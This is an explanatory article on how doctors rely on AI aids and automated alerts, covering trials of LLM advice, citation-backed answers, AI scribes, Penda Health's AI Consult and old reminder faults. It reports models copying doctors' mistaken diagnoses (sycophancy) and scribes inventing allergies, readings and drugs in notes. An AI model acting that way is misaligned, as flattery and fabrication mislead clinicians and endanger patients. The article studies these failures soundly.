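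The warnings showed doctors how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical test sets, to remind them that it makes mistakes. This appeared at the top of the panel, and each recommendation had a percentage and a coloured light beside it. According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, a registry site, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

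Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result is encouraging, but the true effect could be too small to matter or as large as the gap in the first trial.

According to the registry entry, the trial's main aim was to improve scores on vignettes with flawed advice. The abstract, though, reports a single difference between the groups and doesn't separate flawed cases from sound ones, so it is unclear whether the gain came from the flawed ones. If the 7.6 points are an average over all six vignettes and the whole gain came from the three flawed ones, doctors did about 15 points better on those. But a green light might also have persuaded doctors to accept good advice they would otherwise have doubted. That would be useful, but it would not protect them against bad advice. The lights could also have done some harm on sound cases.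 The threshold for red is the model's average accuracy, so a correct recommendation that the raters found slightly doubtful would get a red light.

A traffic light is easier for a doctor to use than the heatmaps in Jabbour's study, because the doctor only has to treat a red light as a reason to look again. No group in the trial saw only the light or only the benchmark figure, so the results can't separate their effects.

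Planted errors may also be unusually easy for the raters to catch. The researchers changed a recommendation so that it no longer fitted the case, and a capable model that reads the case afresh has a good chance of noticing. A model's own errors may come from gaps or mistakes in medical texts that all three raters were trained on. GPT-5.1 also both gave the advice and served as one of the raters. If the raters shared the mistake, the light would stay green and give the doctor a false reason to trust the advice. A study of citations gives some idea of how doctors respond to such false reassurance.

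### Real mistakes with citations attached

Many medical chatbots now search a library for passages relevant to a question, and a language model then answers from those passages and cites them. Developers hope this will reduce invented facts and let doctors check the answers.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built CORA, a system of this kind for skin disease. For the experiment, Llama-4 Scout, a model that a clinic could run on its own computers, wrote CORA's answers, drawing on 72 European guidelines and a standard textbook. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each took 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the doctor first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and finally kept or changed the original choice. The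 researchers did not plant any of CORA's errors. The invitation did not mention that there would be errors, and the doctors never learned which answers were right.

With CORA's help, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions. Thirty-seven doctors improved and one got worse. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

Both measures of reliance are based on cases in which the doctor and CORA initially disagreed. CORA was right in 171 of the cases in which the doctor started out wrong, and the doctor switched to the right answer in 110 of them, a correct-advice uptake (RAIR) of 64.3%. CORA was wrong in 48 of the cases in which the doctor started out right, and the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of them, a wrong-advice resistance (RSR) of 64.6%. Chanda and colleagues argue that the doctors were telling good advice from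 bad, since pure deference would push uptake towards 100% and resistance towards zero. This fairly describes the average, but the average combines two very different situations.

| Doctor's judgement of the citations | Correct advice adopted (RAIR) | Wrong advice resisted (RSR) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

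Every answer in the experiment had citations, so the table compares results by whether doctors thought the citations supported the answer, not answers with and without citations. Doctors followed correct advice more than twice as often when they thought the citations supported it. When they saw support for wrong advice, they abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

### Why citations increase both kinds of following

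A doctor who disagrees with an aid needs some way to settle the matter, but a guideline passage cited by the aid is less independent than it looks. The search retrieved the passage because it resembled the question, and the model that wrote the answer also selected the citation.

Suppose a doctor treating a pregnant woman for a skin infection chooses an antibiotic that is safe in pregnancy. The aid recommends doxycycline, which doctors usually avoid in pregnancy, and cites a guideline that lists it as a treatment for this infection in adults. The cited passage is genuine, but it doesn't mention pregnancy, which is the deciding fact in this case. A hurried doctor may see that the passage matches the aid's answer and switch to doxycycline. If the aid had offered no source, the doctor would have had to think about the patient again.

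When the answer is right, the same habit helps, because the doctor learns something true from the passage and corrects a mistake. The two situations feel alike to the doctor, so citations that look supportive make doctors more likely to follow both good and bad advice. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage that is on the right topic but doesn't establish the answer could be more dangerous than no passage.

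It is reasonable for doctors to give weight to citations. On the questions that three doctors rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support in at least one citation, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. The table shows a similar pattern in disagreements where exactly one of the two, the doctor or CORA, was right. When the doctor saw support, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases, or 84%. When the doctor saw none, CORA was still right in 50 of 75, and the doctors rejected 33 correct answers and 23 wrong ones. Part of the problem was that they trusted CORA too little when its citations looked weak. A doctor who always copied CORA would have scored 87.5%, higher than the doctors scored with its help, but would have caught none of its mistakes.

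The study can't prove that the citations changed the doctors' minds. The doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already half believed it may have been readier to call a passage supportive. The figures for resistance also rest on only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle the question, in which researchers pair right and wrong answers with supporting passages, contradictory passages, passages that only match the topic, or no passages.

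Written explanations seem to persuade in a similar way. Bokov and colleagues cite a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors of their own. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that physicians who had seen a biased answer often failed to improve or did worse, and that showing them the model's full reasoning didn't undo this. The estimate is extremely imprecise, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio from about 7 to nearly 7,000. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent wording does harm by itself, but found no study that had tested this directly.

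### When the aid gets worse and the doctors carry on as before

The two reliance rates make it possible to estimate how good an aid has to be. Let *a* be the share of cases that a doctor gets right alone and *q* the share that the aid gets right. The aid helps when the doctor is wrong, the aid is right and the doctor switches. It harms when the doctor is right, the aid is wrong and the doctor gives in. If the doctor's errors and the aid's are independent, the change in accuracy is

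gain = (1 − *a*) · *q* · RAIR − *a* · (1 − *q*) · (1 − RSR).

With Chanda's values (*a* = 0.708, RAIR = 0.643, RSR = 0.646), the results per 100 cases are as follows.

| Aid's accuracy | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16.9 | 2.5 | +14.4 |
| 80% | 15.0 | 5.0 | +10.0 |
| 70% | 13.1 | 7.5 | +5.6 |
| 57% | 10.7 | 10.8 | about 0 |
| 50% | 9.4 | 12.5 | −3.1 |

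An aid that is right 60% of the time is less accurate than Chanda's doctors, but it would still help them a little because they accept good advice more often than bad. A doctor who always follows the aid ends up with the aid's accuracy, so for that doctor the break-even point is 70.8%, the doctors' unaided accuracy. Chanda's doctors lowered it to about 57% by being selective.

The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, although missing a melanoma is worse than misnaming a harmless rash. It also assumes that doctors change their answers only when the aid gives them a reason, and that the aid is equally accurate whether the doctor is right or wrong. In the study, CORA was right in 91% of the cases that doctors got right alone and in 80% of those they got wrong, because some questions were hard for both. An aid is therefore somewhat less useful than the formula predicts, since it tends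 to be wrong more often when the doctor is wrong. At CORA's actual accuracy of 87.5%, the formula predicts a gain of 13.3 points, but the doctors gained 11.8. Some of that shortfall comes from six correct answers that doctors changed even though CORA agreed with them.

The break-even point is also imprecise. The confidence interval for resistance runs from 51% to 78%, and that uncertainty alone puts the break-even point anywhere from 45% to 65%.

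For a failing aid, the most important assumption is that RAIR and RSR stay the same while *q* falls. If a new model or outdated guidelines cut the aid's accuracy from 90% to 50%, the same reliance would lower the doctors' accuracy by 3 points instead of raising it by 14. In principle, the doctors could break even again with a small increase in resistance, from 65% to about 74%, but they would have to know that something had changed.

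Citations that look convincing make the aid's benefit fall more steeply as its accuracy declines. As a rough guide, if doctors' reliance always followed the first row of the citation table, the aid would add almost 16 points at 90% accuracy and subtract about 12 at 50%. If reliance followed the second row, the aid would add only 8 points at 90% but still add 2 at 50%. These figures come from small groups, so the pattern is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

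The same arithmetic helps interpret Qazi's first trial. For doctors like Chanda's, an aid that was always right would raise accuracy by nearly 19 points, and one that was right half of the time would lower it by 3. That 22-point difference is close to the 18-point gap that Qazi and colleagues found in first-choice diagnoses. Most of it is improvement that doctors with the worse aid missed, and only 3 points are accuracy they would have had without any aid. Doctors in Lahore may behave differently from dermatologists answering multiple-choice questions. Still, a large gap between the results of good and bad advice doesn't by itself mean that doctors given bad advice would have done much better alone.

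### Whether the doctor or the AI should answer first

Having doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's might help protect their judgement. Everett and colleagues compared answering before and after seeing the AI's analysis in a trial with 70 US physicians, nearly all of them in internal medicine. They used a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently, then set its own diagnoses beside the doctor's, point out where they disagreed and criticise both. Twenty-seven doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first with the help of conventional resources, pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and could then revise them.

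Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion, and 85% when it gave its opinion first. The AI alone averaged 87%. The 3-point difference between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference. On the parts of the score that matter most to a patient, the final diagnosis and the next steps, the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

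This supports showing the AI's suggestion first only if the AI is good enough. An early suggestion probably has more influence than a late one, and most suggestions in this trial were worth following. With a worse model, the same influence would be bad for the patient. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show how much answering first would have protected the doctors from wrong suggestions. In Pesapane's mammography study, radiologists followed wrong suggestions about equally often in either order, which suggests that answering first may offer little protection.

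Answering first also leaves a useful record. Doctors in the second group had written down their own answers, so the researchers could count how often their scores changed after they saw the AI's. Scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, nearly always by one point out of four. Researchers can't count these changes when the AI goes first, because they don't know what the doctor would otherwise have thought. A hospital watching for a rise in disagreements would need the same kind of record.

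The record is useful only if the AI's opinion is independent of the doctor's. To test this, the trial's researchers checked how often the AI's list included all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses in a sample of 58 cases. This happened in 3% of cases when the AI had not seen the doctor's answers and in 48% when it had, despite the instruction to work independently. Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy.

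*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes how a doctor's mistaken guess can steer a model, whose confident answer then seems to confirm the guess. This would be hard to detect by counting disagreements, because a model that copies its users will rarely disagree with them, however unreliable it has become.

A sensible design would have the doctor answer first and hide that answer from the model until the model has given its own. None of these trials tested that design, which would probably take longer. Cases took 57 seconds longer when the doctor went first, a difference that was not statistically significant, and 92 seconds longer after the researchers excluded the six doctors who had not followed the procedure. All six were in the group that was supposed to answer first, and some had pasted in the case without their own answers. If one doctor in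 seven skips a step with a facilitator on hand, a busy clinic can expect more doctors to skip it unless the software enforces it.

### From written cases to patients

All of these experiments used written cases, which make the model's errors look more independent of the doctor's than they would be in a clinic. A vignette gives both the doctor and the model the relevant history, examination and test results. In a clinic, the model may have only what the doctor typed. A doctor who doesn't hear a heart murmur won't mention it, and the model will then reason soundly to the same wrong diagnosis. The two would be wrong together more often than in any of these trials, so the aid could correct fewer errors. Everett and colleagues add that models learn from texts that include many such case descriptions, so the format may suit them.

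Chanda's questions favoured CORA in another way. The researchers used only the 45.5% of the original questions for which CORA's search had rated the evidence it found as sufficient. Doctors in practice would also ask questions that did not meet this criterion.

A vignette treats every wrong answer as final, whereas in practice doctors can revise a diagnosis when a test result doesn't fit, or when a colleague or the patient's recovery gives them reason to doubt it. A wrong first diagnosis may do little damage if the next steps are sensible, but a wrong decision to send a patient home can be irreversible. A percentage score captures this difference poorly.

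The trials were also short. A trial of six cases in 75 minutes can show that doctors will follow a wrong recommendation, but not whether they would check less after a year of good ones or begin to suspect an aid that had been wrong three times in a week. The frequent errors in Qazi's trial could also have made the doctors more wary, as with the sham mammography aid.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* came closer to practice by testing suggestions that arrived during a simulated consultation, while the physician was still gathering information. Advice at that stage may influence which questions the physician asks as well as the final answer.

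The most reassuring evidence comes from a randomised trial with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that some specialists received help from a chatbot called PreA before seeing a patient. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish their notes from those of specialists without the chatbot, and there were no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote. It is evidence against wholesale copying, but a doctor who accepts one wrong diagnosis in fifty and otherwise works as usual would produce notes that look almost the same as everyone else's.

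## Assistants in daily use: note-writing tools and advice inside the record

Doctors also use language models to write their notes, usually through an AI scribe, which listens to the visit and drafts the note. The draft includes a diagnosis, a list of drugs and a plan, even though a scribe isn't meant to give advice, and a doctor who signs it unread accepts all three. Doctors have good reasons to want a scribe. A geriatrician in Ontario told JMIR, a publisher of health research journals, that his lets him look patients in the eye and gets him home half an hour earlier.

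### From the recording to the signed note

Speech-recognition software transcribes the recording. A language model then picks out the medically relevant details and arranges them under the usual headings, such as history of the illness, physical examination, and assessment and plan. The clinician moves the draft into the patient's record, corrects it and signs it.

Mistakes in the transcript can be easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a clinic's account of its Dutch-language scribe, reports that the tool transcribed the stomach drug pantoprazole as *plantenzorg*, which means plant care. Mistakes in the note written from the transcript look more plausible. The review *For the record* points out that a transcript only has to match what people said, whereas a note requires judgement about what is relevant and what can safely be left out. One of the cardiology clinic's draft notes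 contained the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient described their history of cancer. The chemotherapy was presumably part of another doctor's plan, which the model attributed to the cardiologist.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from notes that language models had written in 18 experimental set-ups. The rate of invented content was 1.47% and the rate of omissions was 3.45%. Of the inventions, 44% could have affected the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

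Even a low error rate per sentence can affect many notes, because each note has many sentences. If a note has 30 sentences (a length assumed for illustration) and errors fall independently, the chance that it contains at least one invented statement is 1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰, or 36%. The chance of at least one serious invention is about 18%. Real errors probably cluster in difficult visits, so more notes would be free of them than this calculation suggests.

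Published error rates depend on what researchers count. *Beyond human ears*, a paper on the risks of AI scribes, notes that some studies count only false statements, while others also count omissions and clinical inconsistencies.

Error rates for scribes in real clinics are harder to establish, because researchers seldom have an independent account of what was said. In an outpatient trial described in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey reported invented content, and a fifth of those said it was frequent. Examples included drug allergies, blood pressure readings and smoking habits that nobody had discussed. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* relied on clinicians to audit their own notes, and both methods miss any errors that clinicians don't notice.

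Simulated visits avoid this problem because the researchers know what the note should contain. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that used video as well as audio incorrectly recorded 46 of 2,160 details from medication histories. Ontario used simulated conversations to test 20 scribes that it approved for its doctors, and the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) brought the results to public attention. Every product made at least one error. *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* reports that nine invented information about the patient and 17 missed important details about mental health. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026). The Ontario figures count products that failed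 at least once, so they don't measure how often a doctor using one would encounter an error.

### Why missing text is harder to catch

When a doctor checks a draft note, omissions are harder to notice than false statements. If the draft mentions a drug allergy that the patient never had, the doctor can compare that claim with her memory of the visit. But to notice that the draft leaves out the patient's remark about feeling hopeless, she has to remember the remark without a prompt. By the end of a long clinic, the draft may be her best reminder of what the patient said, leaving her little else to check it against.

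Omissions are also common, and all six products compared in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* left something out. A fixed list of headings helps a little, since an empty space under "allergies" is easier to notice than a missing remark. But the scribe in the medication-history study once recorded a prawn allergy as "nil known", which fills the space and looks as if the clinician had asked about allergies.

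*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians edited most AI-assisted notes before signing, most heavily in the assessment and plan. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, and found 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements, about nine per note. Of the edited passages, 40% involved tests or procedures, 30% symptoms and 27% medication. One clinician corrected the dose of an epilepsy drug from "Keppra one pump" to "Keppra 500 mg".

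The sample contained only notes that clinicians had edited, so it can't show how many notes they signed without editing. Not every edit corrects an error, because clinicians also add details that nobody said and rearrange text to suit their specialty. Editing also takes time, and in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, some clinicians said that proofreading cancelled out the time the tool had saved them.

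The amount clinicians edit a scribe's drafts is an ambiguous measure of its quality, because it can stay the same while more errors reach the record. To use invented numbers, suppose a month's drafts contain 100 errors and clinicians correct 80, leaving 20 in the signed notes. The scribe then gets worse and produces 160 errors a month, while clinicians, reassured by months of decent drafts, catch only half. They still make 80 corrections, but the signed notes now contain 80 errors. A fall in editing is also ambiguous, because it could mean better drafts or less checking.

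Once a doctor signs the note, an error in it becomes evidence for other clinicians. If an AI scribe adds a false penicillin allergy and the doctor misses it, an emergency doctor may choose a less effective antibiotic months later. Nothing in the note distinguishes the false line from the lines the first doctor checked. If the emergency doctor repeats the allergy in her own note, a third doctor may take the two notes as independent confirmation. Software that reads the record will also treat the allergy as a fact.

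Human-written notes also have gaps. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* describes missing data as particularly common in existing intensive-care documentation. *For the record* says that AI-written notes score well for organisation and thoroughness and that reviewers often prefer them. An AI scribe could therefore improve the average record while introducing errors that readers aren't used to looking for.

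### AI Consult: software that checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, clinical officers write the record themselves and a tool called AI Consult checks it for mistakes. Clinical officers train for three years and then spend a year as interns. Each time one of them finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record so far to the language model GPT-4o. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician may open or ignore. The clinician must acknowledge a red warning before continuing but can leave the decision unchanged.

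Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She credits AI Consult with helping her and says she would have missed it on any other day.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) was the first large study of AI Consult. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, and the researchers analysed 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, judged the written records of a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in history-taking, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The 13% reduction meant one fewer visit with a treatment error in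 every 14.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The physicians judged care from the records alone, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long in the group with AI Consult and 490 in the other group. Some of the apparent improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore be better documentation of the same care. The physicians also agreed only modestly with one another about what counted as an error.

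The table uses the same ratings to show how often the physicians found an error in each part of the visit, grouped by AI Consult's final colour for that part. It includes visits by clinicians who never saw the colours, because the software also ran silently for the comparison group.

| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
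| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

Red marked riskier decisions about diagnosis and treatment, but it was almost no help in judging whether clinicians had ordered the right tests. Green was also weak reassurance, since the physicians found an error in a third of the treatments that ended with a green tick. A clinician who took the tick as approval would be at risk of the omission errors that readers make with unmarked mammograms.

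### Warnings that clinicians ignored or never saw

Korom and colleagues measured the share of visits that ended with at least one red warning unresolved. At the start, it was 35–40% both for clinicians who had AI Consult and for those who couldn't see its warnings. Penda's reviewers found the warnings generally sound, so clinicians were apparently ignoring much useful advice.

Staff watched clinicians at work in every clinic and found that advice from AI Consult, a newly deployed language-model tool, often came too late to act on. Its responses had slowed as more people used it at once, a problem that tests before the launch had not revealed. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during the first month after the launch, after AI Consult had generated several red warnings that recommended oxygen and another look at the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw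 them, because red warnings were not yet reliably visible and the software did not yet record acknowledgements.

Penda's engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Its managers asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit rather than after the patient had left for the pharmacy, and enthusiastic colleagues coached them each week. Each clinician also received their own rate of unresolved red warnings and their rank among peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% in the comparison group. The tool's effect also grew, from 4% fewer treatment errors in the first month to 13% fewer afterwards. Penda made these changes within weeks of one another, so the study can't show which mattered most.

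Ranking clinicians this way carries a risk because they get as much credit for clearing a wrong warning as a right one. They can also clear some warnings by rewording the note. Korom and colleagues found that the share of visits in which the first draft triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35%, which they interpret as learning. Some of the drop may reflect better medicine, and some may reflect skill at wording notes to avoid warnings.

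### What happened to the patients

A larger test of AI Consult's effect on patients followed almost immediately. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death.

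Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the raw difference partly because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group.

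Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures. Its results make a benefit that large unlikely but do not rule out a smaller one. The clinicians' notes were better with AI Consult, as in the earlier study, but 98% of the comparison group avoided treatment failure, so fewer mistakes in the notes could do little to improve this outcome. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended. Many clinicians in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult that spring, and any lasting lessons from it would have reduced the difference between the groups.

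A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial. They rated about 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered only 28.4% of these responses justified. Because most of the advice was sound, the main problem was probably that clinicians used too little of it. This trial added no incentives to follow the tool, unlike the coaching period of the earlier study. The review covered only red warnings, so it did not assess the problems that AI Consult missed.

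### Where an unnoticed error ends up

Scribe software's errors go into the record if a tired doctor stops reading its drafts. AI Consult is the safer design when people are inattentive, at least against commission errors, because its wrong advice does nothing until somebody acts on it. If a tired clinical officer dismisses its warnings, the patient gets the care they would have had without the tool.

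This advantage lasts only as long as clinicians keep checking their own work. A clinician who knows a red warning will appear if she forgets a patient's temperature may stop trying to remember it. If the warning then stops appearing, she is worse off than before she had the tool. In one of Penda's safety reports, a woman in early pregnancy received a drug that is unsafe at that stage, and AI Consult did not suggest an alternative. The clinician made the original mistake, but a colleague who relied on the software to catch such mistakes would have had no second chance to notice it.

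A failing scribe also leaves more evidence than a failing AI Consult, because its users see a draft after every visit. If AI Consult stops detecting problems, it shows a run of green ticks, as it would if the care were good. The ticks confirm that the software is running, but not that the model's judgement is still sound.

### When the model changes

The two Penda studies of AI Consult and the scribe studies above do not compare a tool before and after a model update, so they provide no well-documented case of an update making a deployed medical assistant worse. The clearest deterioration in these studies was the slow responses at Penda, which were caused by heavy use.

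Updates are likely to matter. In the intensive-care study, different language models wrote different notes from the same instructions. AI Consult's threshold for a red warning depends on written instructions and examples, which a new model could apply more strictly or more leniently. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time.

Even a careful trial can leave it unclear which version of a model was tested. Agweyu and colleagues name the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but they enrolled their first patients on 22 April. Either the model changed during the trial or the label is imprecise, and the main result covers the whole period. The Ontario results have a similar problem. Canadian Healthcare Technology dates the testing to before the province recommended the scribes in 2024, while the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, says the findings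 apply to tools in use through summer 2025. A doctor who read about the audit in 2026 couldn't tell whether it described the software she was using.

To detect a harmful update, the clinic or vendor would have to store the model's version with every output and run the old and new models on the same visits before switching. Penda already has the means to do this, because its software can run without showing anything to clinicians and its managers can see the results of more than 8,000 model calls a day. If a new model raised the share of red results from 10% to 12% (invented figures), the daily count would rise from about 800 to 960. Chance alone would typically move it by about 27, so the change would stand out within a day. To tell whether the new model was finding more real problems or raising more false alarms, physicians would have to review a sample of the visits on which the two models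 disagreed.

For a scribe, the equivalent is a set of simulated conversations, like those used in Ontario, that the hospital replays after each update. If the new version has begun to leave out what patients say about their mental health, comparing its notes with the script will reveal the omission, even if the notes look complete.

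## Alerts and risk calculators that were wrong for years

Older and simpler aids provide well-documented cases of an aid that broke in daily use and stayed broken, which the studies of scribes and AI Consult did not catch. A real reminder at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston failed in almost the same way as the invented antibiotic warning that stopped when a pharmacy renumbered its drug list. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated that fault and three others in the hospital's outpatient record system. The hospital had built the system itself, so the researchers could read its source code, search its logs and interview the people who ran it.

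### The thyroid reminder

Amiodarone treats irregular heart rhythms, but it often makes the thyroid gland underactive and sometimes overactive. The hospital therefore wanted patients on the drug to have a thyroid blood test every year. Its reminder appeared when a patient had been taking amiodarone for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year. The rule behind the reminder identified amiodarone by an internal code, 40.

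In November 2009 amiodarone's code changed to 7099, but nobody updated the reminder rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code in their records, so their reminders continued. Patients who started it later had the new code, which the rule did not recognise.

For the first year this made no difference, because no patient gets a reminder until they have taken the drug for a year. After that, the number of reminders fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code replaced them. Because the reminder still appeared correctly for some patients, a doctor could be unaware that it was missing for others.

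In February 2013, Adam Wright was demonstrating the system for a study comparing record software from several vendors, and he happened to choose the thyroid reminder as his example. The reminder did not appear for several test patients who had been on amiodarone for more than a year and had never had the thyroid test. The hospital corrected the rule the next day. The error had gone unrecognized for three years and three months.

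The researchers estimated how many reminders had gone missing by fitting a straight line to the daily counts from before and after the fault, allowing for quieter weekends. By that estimate, 33,293 reminders should have appeared during the fault, but only 23,519 did, a shortfall of 9,774, or 29%. Almost none of the loss fell in the first year, so the share missing by the end must have been well above 29%.

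### The lead test for two-year-olds

After the failed demonstration, the team plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts to look for odd patterns. The graph that stood out immediately was for a reminder to test two-year-olds for blood lead, which had dropped off abruptly in 2009, stopped, and come back in 2011. Similar reminders for children aged one, three and four had continued as usual. Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children.

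The cause was hard to find. Staff were supposed to record every change to a rule in a separate database, but the database showed no change to this one since 2006. The record system also kept an automatic log, but a bug made it impossible to reconstruct the sequence of changes. The researchers eventually had old backup tapes restored and read the rule as it stood at the time.

Someone had added two conditions to the rule, one about the child's sex and one about smoking, without specifying which answers should count. The software treated unfinished conditions as false, so the reminder could never appear. Wright and colleagues suspect that an employee meant to edit a different rule. The employee would then have tested that one, and the hospital did not routinely retest the others.

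Someone later removed the two conditions, also without recording it. The reminder had been working again for more than a year before the researchers learned of the failure. They estimate that 176,708 reminders failed to appear over 850 days, about 208 a day.

The number of children was much smaller than the number of reminders. The system repeated the reminder whenever a new user opened a child's chart or someone changed the chart, so one visit could account for several. If each child would have triggered 20 reminders (an invented figure), the total would represent about 8,800 children. Many of the children probably had the test anyway, because doctors can remember it without a prompt. The researchers counted reminders, not missed tests or cases of lead poisoning, so the harm is unknown.

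The harm from the thyroid fault is also unknown, but *Thyroid Monitoring and Amiodarone-Induced Thyroid Disease in Australian General Practice* suggests that a reminder to test is useful. Of 1,306 patients who started long-term amiodarone, 17.3% had no thyroid test on record in the next 18 months. Over a quarter of those tested developed a thyroid disorder. The rate among untested patients may be lower, because doctors test more readily when they suspect a problem.

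### Why people report extra alerts and not missing ones

The other two faults at the Brigham produced too many alerts. One came from a software upgrade meant to make the code easier to maintain without changing what it did. Instead, reminders appeared for the wrong patients, often several times. The chart of a healthy two-month-old boy showed reminders for a mammogram, a cervical smear and a cholesterol test. Many users complained immediately.

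The other involved a reminder to prescribe an antiplatelet drug, such as aspirin, to patients with coronary artery disease who were not already taking one. To check what patients were taking, the record system used a separate drug-classification service. After someone restarted that service's server, a database fault made it report that no drug was an antiplatelet. Every patient with coronary disease then appeared not to be taking one, so doctors saw reminders to prescribe aspirin to patients already taking it.

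| Fault | Difference from the expected number of alerts | Duration | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid reminder | 9,774 too few | 3 years 3 months | A failed demonstration |
| Lead reminder | 176,708 too few | 850 days | Graphs of past alert counts |
| Upgrade (all alerts) | 859,182 too many | A few days | Users' complaints |
| Antiplatelet reminder | 69,592 too many | 19 days | Users' complaints |

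A mistaken alert interrupts the doctor, who can usually tell from the patient in front of her that it is wrong. A missing alert is harder to notice, because a working reminder also stays off the screen when the patient has had the test. A doctor who relies on the reminder will assume the patient is up to date. A more careful doctor who orders the test from memory protects her patient but has little reason to wonder why no reminder appeared.

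When software stops recognising a drug, alerts can disappear or multiply, depending on whether the rule checks for the drug's presence or its absence. The thyroid rule had to find amiodarone in the record, so when the drug was no longer recognised, no alert appeared, and the fault lasted for years. The antiplatelet rule had to find that no antiplatelet was recorded, so the same kind of fault made the reminder appear for everyone with coronary disease and brought complaints almost immediately.

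Complaints prompted the repair of the antiplatelet fault, but the hospital's technical teams still needed weeks to trace it to the classification service. Wright and colleagues were also surprised to find that users often knew about faults that the hospital's safety leaders and software developers were mostly unaware of.

To see whether other hospitals had similar problems, the researchers surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who answered, 27 had seen at least one malfunction, and 19 saw them at least once a year. The researchers recruited through a professional mailing list and do not claim that the sample is representative. People who had seen a malfunction may have been more willing to answer.

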